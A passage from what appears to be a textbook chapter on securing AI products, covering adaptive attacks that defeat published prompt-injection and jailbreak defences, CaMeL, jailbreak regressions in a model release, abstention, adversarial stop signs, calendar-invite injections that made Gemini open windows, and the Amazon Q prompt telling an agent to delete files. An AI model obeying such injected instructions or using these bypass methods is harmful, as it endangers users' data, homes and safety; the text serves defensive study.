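Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Those evaluations generally used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues used automated attacks that propose a hostile text, score the result and use the score to improve the next attempt. In one version, a language model suggested changes to the most successful texts so far. In another, the researchers trained a language model by rewarding it for texts that worked. The table gives the results.

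| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to set trusted text apart | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
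| StruQ | Separates request and data, and trains the model to respect the separation | Prompt injection | 100% of cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Check text with a separate detector | Prompt injection | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
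| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Earlier tests had found much lower success rates. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks for AI agents, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The paper introducing MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on the same benchmark.

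StruQ tries to apply the remedy for SQL injection by putting the request and the data in separate channels. The model still had to learn not to follow instructions in the data channel, and attack texts that imitated messages from the system got around this defense.

The detectors missed many successful injections because they looked like routine office messages. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many legitimate messages, and the detectors already had higher false positive rates than the other defences. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

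These attackers did have unusual advantages. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a detector they could see its confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails hostile text to a stranger's assistant sees no score and may never learn whether the attack worked.

The study by Nasr and colleagues also included a contest with more than 500 human participants, who had only limited information and feedback. They found successful attacks in every scenario they faced, including 265 against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. On a subset of scenarios used to compare human and automated attacks, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

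People find attacks on language models more reliably than automated programs do. The reverse is true of image classifiers, where simple programs can use the gradient to find adversarial examples far more reliably than people do. Gradients are a poor guide for text because it changes one word at a time, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. A supplier that has tested its assistant only with automated attacks has therefore probably missed some that a person would find.

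The 12 defences did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers or the adversarial training that OpenAI used for Astra, so the results don't show that those two fail.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

All of these defences depend on a model recognising hostile text. Another approach is to design the surrounding software so that the model does little damage when it misses an attack. The leading example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

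Suppose a customer tells the delivery assistant, "Text my parcel's arrival time to the neighbour named in my order note." CaMeL uses two language models to handle this. The first, called the privileged model, sees the customer's request but never the note. It writes a short program with four steps:

1. Fetch the order note.
2. Extract the neighbour's phone number from it.
3. Look up the arrival time.
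4. Send the time to that number.

The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the note and extracts the number but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program step by step.

This design fixes the choice and order of steps, called the control flow, before any model reads untrusted text. If the note contains an instruction to send the customer's door code as well, the program doesn't send it, because no step looks it up. Even if the quarantined model follows the instruction, it can only return a wrong value where the program expects a phone number.

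An arrival time sent to the wrong phone number could still reach a burglar, so CaMeL also controls the data flow, meaning which values can reach which tools. It labels each value with its source and who may see it, and applies the same restrictions to anything calculated from that value. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the labels against a policy. The firm's policy might allow messages to a number taken from a note only after the customer has confirmed it.

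If the software and policies are correct, untrusted text cannot add a step or send data anywhere a policy forbids, however it is worded. This is a much stronger claim than a low attack success rate, because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the quarantined model's output is true, so a hostile product review can still produce a misleading summary. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who get too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them. The software must also control every way data can leave. To stop EchoLeak, for example, it would have to treat displaying a link as sending data.

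CaMeL also makes an agent less capable. In the revised version of the paper, an agent with CaMeL's guarantees in place solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

It works worst on tasks where the next step depends on what the untrusted text says, such as "do whatever the email asks". The blue gate is a mild case. The firm could handle it by having the quarantined model pick from a fixed list of places to leave a parcel. An unusual but reasonable request would then fail, and the customer would have to speak to a person.

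### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

In December 2025 the NCSC argued that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection. Its article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warns developers not to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection, because language models make no internal distinction between data and instructions. The NCSC compares such a model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable".

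The NCSC advises making attacks less likely and limiting what a successful one can do. For instance, when a model reads a message from an outsider, the software should reduce the model's permissions to those the outsider would have. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the NCSC suggests that a language model may not suit the product.

Astra's failure rate of 0.21% seems low enough for a low-stakes product, since companies already live with employees who sometimes fall for fraudulent emails. The comparison is weaker where one model serves a million customers. Employees don't all make the same mistake at once, but an attacker who finds a text that works on the model can use it against every customer until the provider notices.

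CaMeL supports the better reply that a system can be secure even if its model isn't. If the policies are right, an injection can fool the quarantined model without causing a forbidden action. This is consistent with the NCSC's advice, which also recommends ordinary software controls around the model. But "cannot be eliminated" then applies more to the model's confusion than to every harmful consequence. A developer can rule out some consequences completely by giving up the tasks that require the same actions.

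A future kind of model might keep instructions and data separate internally, and the NCSC's argument doesn't rule this out. But StruQ's failure suggests that training a model to keep the two separate is not enough, and products sold today have to use existing models.

### Jailbreak resistance in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI uses three layers of protection against misuse: the model's own refusals, classifiers that monitor conversations, and later analysis to find and disrupt abuse. Jailbreak resistance improved sharply with GPT-6 Astra and then slipped with the next release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

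OpenAI tested jailbreaks on Astra without its classifiers, so the results cover only the first layer of defense, the model itself. One set of tests used fixed prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse by comparison. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned the habits of the attackers it was trained against.

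A second set used attackers that could read the model's replies and adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, a much stricter standard than an average success rate. Astra again did better than its predecessors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI says it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), early tests showed these regressions relative to GPT-6 Astra.

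SecureBio, an outside tester, found a related weakness before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model, with its biological classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests in SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark, a test of biological misuse. Earlier models tested in the same way had refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

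This is a good reason to have more than one layer, since the classifiers compensated for a weak model. It is also a reason to test each layer separately, because testing the finished product would not have revealed the model's weakness.

The protection from several layers is easy to overestimate. If the model stops 90% of attacks and a classifier stops 95%, only 0.5% get through both, provided the two fail independently. An attacker who searches for prompts that beat both can succeed much more often.

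Stricter refusals also have drawbacks. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on higher-risk cyber requests in GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that this limits some legitimate research into software vulnerabilities. The new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks.

For a company that buys its model from a supplier, the regression means that a newer and more capable version may be easier to attack. The delivery firm might test its assistant thoroughly in October and receive a different model in November under almost the same name. Its contract with the supplier should let it stay on the old version until it has repeated its tests on the new one.

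## Failing gracefully under attack

Some attacks will get past any defence, so the maker of an AI product also has to plan what happens next. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the framework for managing AI risk from the US standards institute NIST, calls a system resilient if it withstands unexpected events, or if it keeps working as conditions change and can "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". It also defines resilience more narrowly, as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected event.

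### Fail-closed, fail-open and fail-operational designs

NIST doesn't specify which functions a product should give up first. Engineers usually choose between three designs.

A fail-closed product stops the service when a part fails. A customer-service chatbot is fail-closed if it sends no answers while the classifier that checks them is down. A fail-open product keeps running without the failed part. An office might want its AI email filter to let mail through unfiltered during a fault, because losing email for a day would be worse than receiving spam. A fail-operational product has enough spare equipment to continue its essential task. A driverless taxi needs this on a motorway, where cutting the power could cause a crash, so a second computer must be able to steer it to the roadside.

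When faults are accidental, the maker can choose a design by comparing the harm from stopping with the harm from carrying on. Attackers complicate this choice because they can cause the fault themselves. An attacker who can crash the email filter can send a fraudulent invoice straight to the accounts department, and one who can crash the chatbot's classifier can shut down customer service.

The delivery firm would probably choose differently for each function. Its assistant could refuse to change an address while a security check is down but still tell customers the opening hours.

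### From detection to learning

A response to an attack has five steps, and each depends on something the firm must have in place beforehand.

| Step | Example at the delivery firm | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A monitor counts 40 address changes in an hour instead of the usual two | A signal that doesn't depend on the attacked model |
| Abstain or fall back | The assistant passes address changes to staff | Staff on duty, or a simpler system that can do the work |
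| Contain | The firm cuts off the assistant's access to customer addresses | Separate permissions for each function, and a switch the model can't operate |
| Recover | Engineers restore the last version they know to be sound | Saved versions, logs and a way to issue new keys |
| Learn | The hostile order note becomes a test for all later versions | Someone with the time and authority to change the product |

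NIST recommends several of these, including real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour. It also asks organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems, which helps with containment because a firm can't disconnect a forgotten test copy of the assistant that still has access to customer addresses.

Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies and drew 34 guidelines from them, 26 on security and eight on safety. The guidelines include switching control between the AI and a person, monitoring for gradual changes in behaviour, and detecting inputs unlike the training data. These are recommendations from the literature, which is weaker evidence than testing each measure under attack.

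### When a model should abstain

A model abstains when it declines to answer and passes the case to a person or a simpler system. The standard rule for when to do this is Chow's rule, which the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. It compares the cost of a correct answer, *C*<sub>c</sub>, a referral, *C*<sub>r</sub>, and an error, *C*<sub>e</sub>. If the chance of error is *p*, answering costs (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>c</sub> + *pC*<sub>e</sub> on average, so the model should abstain when

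$$p > \frac{C_r - C_c}{C_e - C_c}$$

A correct answer usually carries no penalty. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 5 for a referral, the model should abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the same rule in terms of the most likely answer, which the model should give in this example only if its probability is above 95%.

Suppose the delivery assistant gets 1,000 questions, 900 with a 1% chance of error and 100 with a 20% chance. Answering them all would cost 2,900 on average, and referring them all would cost 5,000. Under Chow's rule, the assistant refers only the 100 harder questions, for a total of 1,400.

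The rule requires the true chance of error, which the firm doesn't know. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. In practice the firm would use the model's confidence score and check it against past cases. If the model was right in about 95% of the cases it scored at 95%, the score is a fair estimate for similar future cases.

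That check fails under attack because the attacker chooses the input and can both change the answer and raise the confidence score. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, note that an adversary can easily control a network's reported confidence. Their attack has a setting that keeps altering the image after the label has changed, until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. Even Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack produced wrong answers with an average confidence above the example's 95% threshold.

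An attacker can also defeat abstention without changing any of the model's answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to images that raised a model's confidence where it was wrong and lowered it where it was right. Under their strongest attack on one ImageNet classifier, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. The classifier's overall accuracy stayed the same, so a firm that monitored only accuracy would not have detected the attack. The attack also worked against several other ways of estimating uncertainty, including averaging the scores of several networks. The attacker must know the correct label for each image, which makes the attack harder to use on a large scale.

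Training a model to label inputs correctly under attack doesn't necessarily fix its confidence scores. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared a range of adversarial training methods and found that several made models more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their answers by uncertainty. A firm that chose the model with the best robust accuracy could therefore end up with more errors that its abstention rule misses because the model's confidence is high.

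Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that deals with both problems. The network gives each class an evidence score of zero or more, adds one to each, and divides by the total to get probabilities. With three classes and evidence of 8, 0 and 0, the first class gets 9/11, or 82%. With no evidence, each class gets a third, and the model should abstain. During training, a simulated attacker looks for the small change that distorts these scores most, and the network learns to keep them stable.

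The paper reports a better combination of robustness and uncertainty than earlier methods. But its main comparison uses AutoAttack, which looks for any wrong answer, not specifically for confident ones. The method still needs outside tests that attack the confidence score directly.

### Detecting altered inputs

A separate detector could flag altered inputs regardless of the model's confidence. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and found that an attacker who knew how each one worked could get past all of them. Five added no robustness, three added only a little, and the other two helped only on simple images.

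Two of the detectors used a neural network trained to recognise altered images. On handwritten digits, they caught at least 98% of attacks by someone unaware of the detectors. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they caught 70% of such attacks but also wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and detector as a single network with an extra class for "attack", and used their usual method to find images that this network misclassified without flagging them as attacks. This succeeded every time on digits, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

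The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flagged an image if the outputs differed. It caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They then looked for changes that fooled many of the randomised networks at once, and 98% of attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than before, but people still couldn't see them.

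Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why good detectors are so hard to build. He proved that anyone with a detector that works against changes up to size *ε* could use it to build a classifier that works against changes up to *ε*/2. The new classifier handles an altered image as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, give the label that comes with it.
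2. If it rejects the image, search all images within *ε*/2 for one it accepts, and give that image's label.

The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the original image is accepted and lies within *ε*/2 of the altered one. Any image the search finds is at most *ε*/2 from the altered image, and so at most *ε* from the original. At that distance a working detector accepts only images with the correct label, so the classifier's answer is correct.

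This classifier is impractical because its search would take far too long. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One detector for CIFAR-10 supposedly had 75% robust accuracy against changes of size 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, when the best known classifier managed only 30%. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. More likely, their inventors had tested them against weak attacks, and researchers later broke many of them.

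Tramèr acknowledges that his argument is weaker if a slow classifier is easier to build than a fast one, because a good detector would then be less surprising. He doubts this, because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power. His proof also doesn't cover printed patches, because researchers measure their size in a way that doesn't fit the mathematics. So it can't rule out a good detector for the jacket pattern that hides a pedestrian from the robot.

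### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Even a detector that attackers can't evade has a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a large AI provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That makes 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the chance that a flagged request is hostile is

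$$\frac{95}{95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.94\%$$

At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 42 people working eight-hour days. Carlini and Wagner suggest that researchers report how many attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%. This is useful for comparing detectors, but here a 1% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms a day.

Under Chow's rule, with the values used earlier, the provider shouldn't even send flagged requests to a person. A 0.94% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 0.94, which is less than the loss of 5 from a referral. The detector can still be useful when combined with other measures.

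One option is to review alarms in layers. A slower, more careful model could check only the flagged requests. Suppose it forwards 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones to human reviewers. The reviewers would then see about 86 hostile requests and 200 harmless ones a day, which they could check in under ten hours. But the provider would miss about 14 hostile requests a day instead of five, and more if attackers find inputs that get past both models.

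The provider can also count alarms by account and limit how many requests each account may send. Suppose 500,000 customers each send 20 requests a day, and all 100 hostile requests come from five of them. If the provider investigates only accounts with three or more alarms in a day, it will almost certainly find all five attackers. If false alarms fall at random, it will investigate an innocent customer about once every two days. In practice, false alarms are less random, because a security researcher's legitimate work might trigger the detector all day. Attackers could also stay below this threshold by sending two hostile requests from each account, but they would then need 50 accounts, which would be difficult to open if each required a payment card.

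Finally, the provider can respond to an alarm by reducing permissions instead of blocking the request. At the delivery firm, the assistant might still answer a flagged message but lose the ability to look up addresses or redirect a robot until the customer confirms who they are. Most customers flagged by mistake would notice nothing. If this restriction causes a loss of 0.2 per request on the same scale, that is much less than the expected loss of 0.94 it avoids.

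### Attacks that force a product into its degraded mode

The more readily a product falls back to a safe but limited mode, the more easily an attacker can force it into that mode. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes an "under-confidence attack", which raises a model's uncertainty without changing its answers. In one example, a medical system uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who doesn't know the correct diagnosis can still alter the data so that the system declines to make one.

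Someone could attack the delivery robot by putting up a poster at a crossing that makes its classifier unsure of everything nearby. If the robots stop whenever they are unsure, all 40 that use the crossing each day would get stuck there. If they call a remote operator instead, the attacker could keep the operators busy while another robot needs help.

The operator of a model can also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) demonstrates an attack called Mirage, in which an institution trains a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while staying accurate overall. A lender could use it to turn that group away and present this as caution. The lender's own monitoring wouldn't help, since the lender is the attacker. The paper proposes a cryptographic audit that checks whether the confidence scores match the model's real error rates, without revealing the model to the auditor.

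Attackers can also try to exhaust a product's computing power. A language model needs more computation to write a longer answer. If an ordinary answer takes 300 tokens and an attacker finds a question that makes the model write 30,000, that one question uses about as much computing power as 100 ordinary ones. An AI agent can use even more if a hostile web page makes it keep repeating the same steps.

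A limit on the number of requests does little against an attacker who can overload the product with a few requests that each take a lot of computation. The provider has to limit the computation each customer can use, the length of an answer and the number of steps in a task. It also has to decide what happens when a security check times out. If the product treats a timeout as a pass, an attacker can get a hostile request through by overloading the checker first.

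A product is harder to disable if its parts can be restricted separately. The delivery firm could restrict one customer, one crossing or one function at a time, and reserve a fleet-wide switch for emergencies. The poster would then close only one crossing, and robots could take another route. But small restrictions contain less of a widespread attack, so the firm needs to decide in advance when to use the fleet-wide switch.

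### Recovering from an attack

In July 2025, an attacker got a hostile prompt into a released version of Amazon Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The extension is an AI assistant that can run commands on a programmer's computer, and the prompt told it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker added code to the extension's public repository using an access token that had broader permissions than necessary. An automatic process then included the code in version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and Amazon said the incident had affected no customers' systems.

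Amazon revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. Replacing the credentials is urgent because an attacker with a working token can put the code back. The delivery firm would likewise have to revoke and replace every key its assistant holds, including those for customer records and the robots' controls.

Before restoring anything, a firm needs logs that show what the attacker changed and when. Amazon's engineers could look for the hostile code in the repository's history. For an AI assistant, the logs should also record which version of the model was running, what text it read and which tools it used, since the same question can produce a different answer the next day. The firm should keep the logs where neither the assistant nor anyone using its keys can delete them. They will contain customers' messages, so they need protection of their own.

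Rolling back to an earlier version works well when the attacker has changed the product, as at Amazon. It helps less with prompt injection, because the older model may have the same weakness and the hostile order note will stay in the database until the firm removes it. Rolling back also can't undo what the assistant has already done, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger.

Telling users about a problem is part of fixing it, aside from how disclosure affects their trust. Amazon withdrew version 1.84.0 and also told users to delete any copies, because withdrawing a version doesn't remove it from computers that already have it.

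## Preventing irreversible physical harm

Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo. After an attack, engineers can restore an earlier version of a product, but they can't do the same for an injured person. If a delivery robot knocks down an elderly man and breaks his hip, the firm can correct the robot's classifier that evening and pay him compensation, but he may never walk properly again.

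Developers usually improve AI products by releasing them, counting the mistakes and fixing the causes. This is reasonable when a delivery robot takes a parcel to the wrong house, but after a fatal collision the fix comes too late for the person who died. Even if the robots injure fewer people than the vans they replace, a passer-by who is killed or left with a broken hip gains nothing from the lower total and never agreed to the risk.

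A formula such as Chow's rule, which weighs the penalty for an error against its probability, is not enough to prevent deaths, even if the penalty for a death is very high, because an attacker can falsify the probability. Safety engineers therefore set a limit on how likely a catastrophic failure may be, and ask for evidence that the design stays within it. Some risk has to be accepted, since a firm that refused any chance of a fatal accident could never put a robot on the street. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the limit in commercial aviation as about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

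Nobody can demonstrate such a low rate by trial runs, so most of the evidence has to come from the design. To be 95% confident that its robots kill fewer than one person per billion crossings, the delivery firm would need about three billion crossings without a death, which would take the fleet 137 years at 60,000 crossings a day. Even then, the result would apply only to streets without attackers.

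### How engineers rank hazards

Car makers use ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in the electronics of road vehicles, to decide how much protection a hazard needs. They score severity from 0 to 3, where 3 means that people may well die. They score exposure, or how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, from 0 to 4. They score controllability, or how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm, from 0 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than 90% of them could avoid it.

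The standard combines the scores in a table, which is equivalent to adding them if none is zero. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

The firm could apply the method used for cars to its pavement robot. One hazard is that the robot fails to brake for a pedestrian. A fall can kill an elderly person, so severity is 3. The robot is near pedestrians for most of its working day, so exposure is 4. Most people can step out of the way of a machine moving at walking pace, but some won't notice it, so controllability might be 2. The total is 9, or level C.

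This scheme rates severity mainly by the threat to life, so a permanent but rarely fatal injury, such as losing a finger in the robot's lid, would score low. A firm that wants to prevent irreversible harm has to add such injuries to its list separately.

The exposure score causes a bigger problem when someone is attacking the product. Suppose the robot's camera fails only when a low sun reflects off wet tarmac at one particular angle. That is rare, so exposure is 1, the total drops to 6, and the hazard is rated as needing no special protection. But an attacker with a bright lamp might be able to produce the same glare whenever a robot passes. For any hazard that someone could trigger on purpose, the exposure score should be based on the threat model rather than on how often the conditions occur naturally.

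### When software is the only barrier

The best-known case of a missing barrier is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Several of them died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the machine's history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

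The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. The danger was that the strong beam could fire without the target in place. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. An interlock prevents two states from occurring together, as when a lift can't move while its doors are open. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, did not carry all of these devices over to the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. At a hospital in Texas, an operator who quickly corrected a typing mistake could leave the machine set up partly for one treatment and partly for the other.

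The Therac-20's software contained the same error. On that machine the error blew fuses, but hardware interlocks kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. The older machine's good safety record was therefore partly due to its interlocks, but the manufacturer had treated it as evidence that the software was sound. The manufacturer's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors.

Suppose a delivery robot uses a classifier to detect pedestrians, and a separate circuit cuts power to its wheels when something is close ahead. After two years without an injury, an accountant proposes removing the circuit to save £40 per robot. The injury-free record proves little about the classifier unless the firm has recorded every time the circuit cut power, because the circuit may have stopped robots from hitting pedestrians the classifier missed.

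### Attacks on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested adversarial examples on a real stop sign, using black and white stickers that looked like graffiti. They optimised the pattern over many photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, so that it would keep working as a car approached. In stationary tests from 15 positions, their classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit every time. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

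Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier they attacked and had white-box access to it; they did not test a car's own vision system. They also cropped each image by hand so that it showed only the sign. When they cropped less carefully, the share of images that the classifier labelled as the chosen wrong sign fell to about 70%. A car can't rely on manual cropping, so it needs a detector that finds the sign in a whole street scene before labelling it.

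Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a reply to the sticker work, but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack worked on a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed consistent success against the vision system of one commercial car in real driving.

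In a later, broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent cars from popular brands at 5 mph past altered signs on the roof of a car park. They recreated the three published attacks that had seemed most likely to work on unfamiliar systems, and generated each one on two surrogate models. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign type. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign on its display.

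The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two combinations worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Published success rates predicted poorly which attacks would work. The papers introducing the two successful attacks had reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, while an attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

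Wang and colleagues trace part of the gap to a feature they call spatial memorisation. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its position. When the researchers showed these cars a sign for one second and then hid it, the sign was still in memory a minute later. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent it from detecting the sign at any point in the approach. If the car checks ten times and the stickers have an independent 90% chance of working at each check, they would hide the sign throughout only 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. With a 10% chance at each check, a fake sign would register at least once in 65% of approaches.

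Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six versions of the stop-sign attack, and the car that was fooled had memory. Differences between commercial systems and the academic models used to design the attacks probably matter too.

The low average is also less reassuring than it looks, because someone who wanted to hide stop signs from the vulnerable model could rent one, try all six versions in a car park, and keep the two that worked every time. These were driver-assistance systems with a person at the wheel, though, so the immediate effect of a successful attack was a missing symbol on the dashboard. A missed pedestrian matters much more for the delivery robot, which has no driver. Remembering where it last saw people would make the robot harder to fool with a printed jacket, but because people move, unlike signs, it could rely on that memory for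 only a few seconds.

### Attacks on homes

Attackers can use language models to control devices in a building. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked assistants based on Google's Gemini model by sending calendar invitations with instructions hidden in the title. The assistant read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. After the user's next ordinary message, it opened the flat's windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The researchers used only their own accounts and devices.

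The assistant's calendar component could not open a window itself. Google let only a central model start other components, such as the one for home devices. But the central model read whatever the calendar component returned, including the attacker's instructions, so the separation didn't stop the attack.

Nassi and colleagues graded the damage on several scales. They rated the opened window as minor on the operational scale, because the owner can close it again, but severe on the safety scale, because a burglar could climb in first. Reversibility is difficult to judge because an action that is easy to reverse can have consequences that are hard to reverse. A firm that sorts its assistant's commands into reversible and irreversible ones has to consider what could happen before anyone reverses them.

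Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. The likelihood part of that rating measures how easy an attack is to mount, based on the equipment, skill and preparation it takes, not how often it succeeds. Google's response included better detection of injections and extra user confirmations for sensitive actions. The researchers estimated that measures of this kind could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

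Researchers have also talked robots controlled by language models into unsafe acts.

### A simple controller that overrules the model

In runtime assurance, a separate mechanism monitors the main controller and overrules it when it is about to do something unsafe. The main controller can be a person, such as a pilot, or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues introduce the idea with a rescue from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system the US Air Force had installed less than two years earlier predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

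The classic design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s and has three parts. An advanced controller does the normal driving and does not need to be verified. A baseline controller does something much simpler, such as braking, and engineers verify it in advance. A decision module, also verified, switches control to the baseline controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer bring it back to safety.

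The decision module needs an exact statement of which states are safe. It isn't enough that the robot hasn't hit anything yet. A robot half a metre from a pedestrian at full speed hasn't hit anyone, but it can't stop in time. A state is safe only if braking from that moment would avoid the collision. Engineers write this as a barrier condition, a quantity that must never fall below zero. For the robot it could be

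$$h = d - v\,t_r - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0$$

where *d* is the distance to the nearest object ahead, *v* the robot's speed, *t*<sub>r</sub> its reaction time and *a* its braking deceleration. The two subtracted terms are the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking. At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², they come to 0.4 m and 1.0 m. The robot therefore needs 1.4 m, and the baseline controller must brake before the gap gets any smaller.

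A filter, a gentler alternative to switching, makes the smallest change to the advanced controller's command that keeps *h* at or above zero. With an object 1 m ahead, the filter would let the robot continue at up to 1.64 m/s and lower that limit as the gap closed. Hobbs and colleagues favour filters for smoothness, because a Simplex switch can flip rapidly between the two controllers. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) instead attribute this chattering to filters, so a firm would have to test for it in either design.

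The stopping rule ignores the classifier's label, so a printed jacket can't defeat it, and the firm can retrain the classifier every week without verifying the rule again. This makes runtime assurance well suited to AI products. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for Simplex on the grounds that realistic systems that learn still can't be completely verified.

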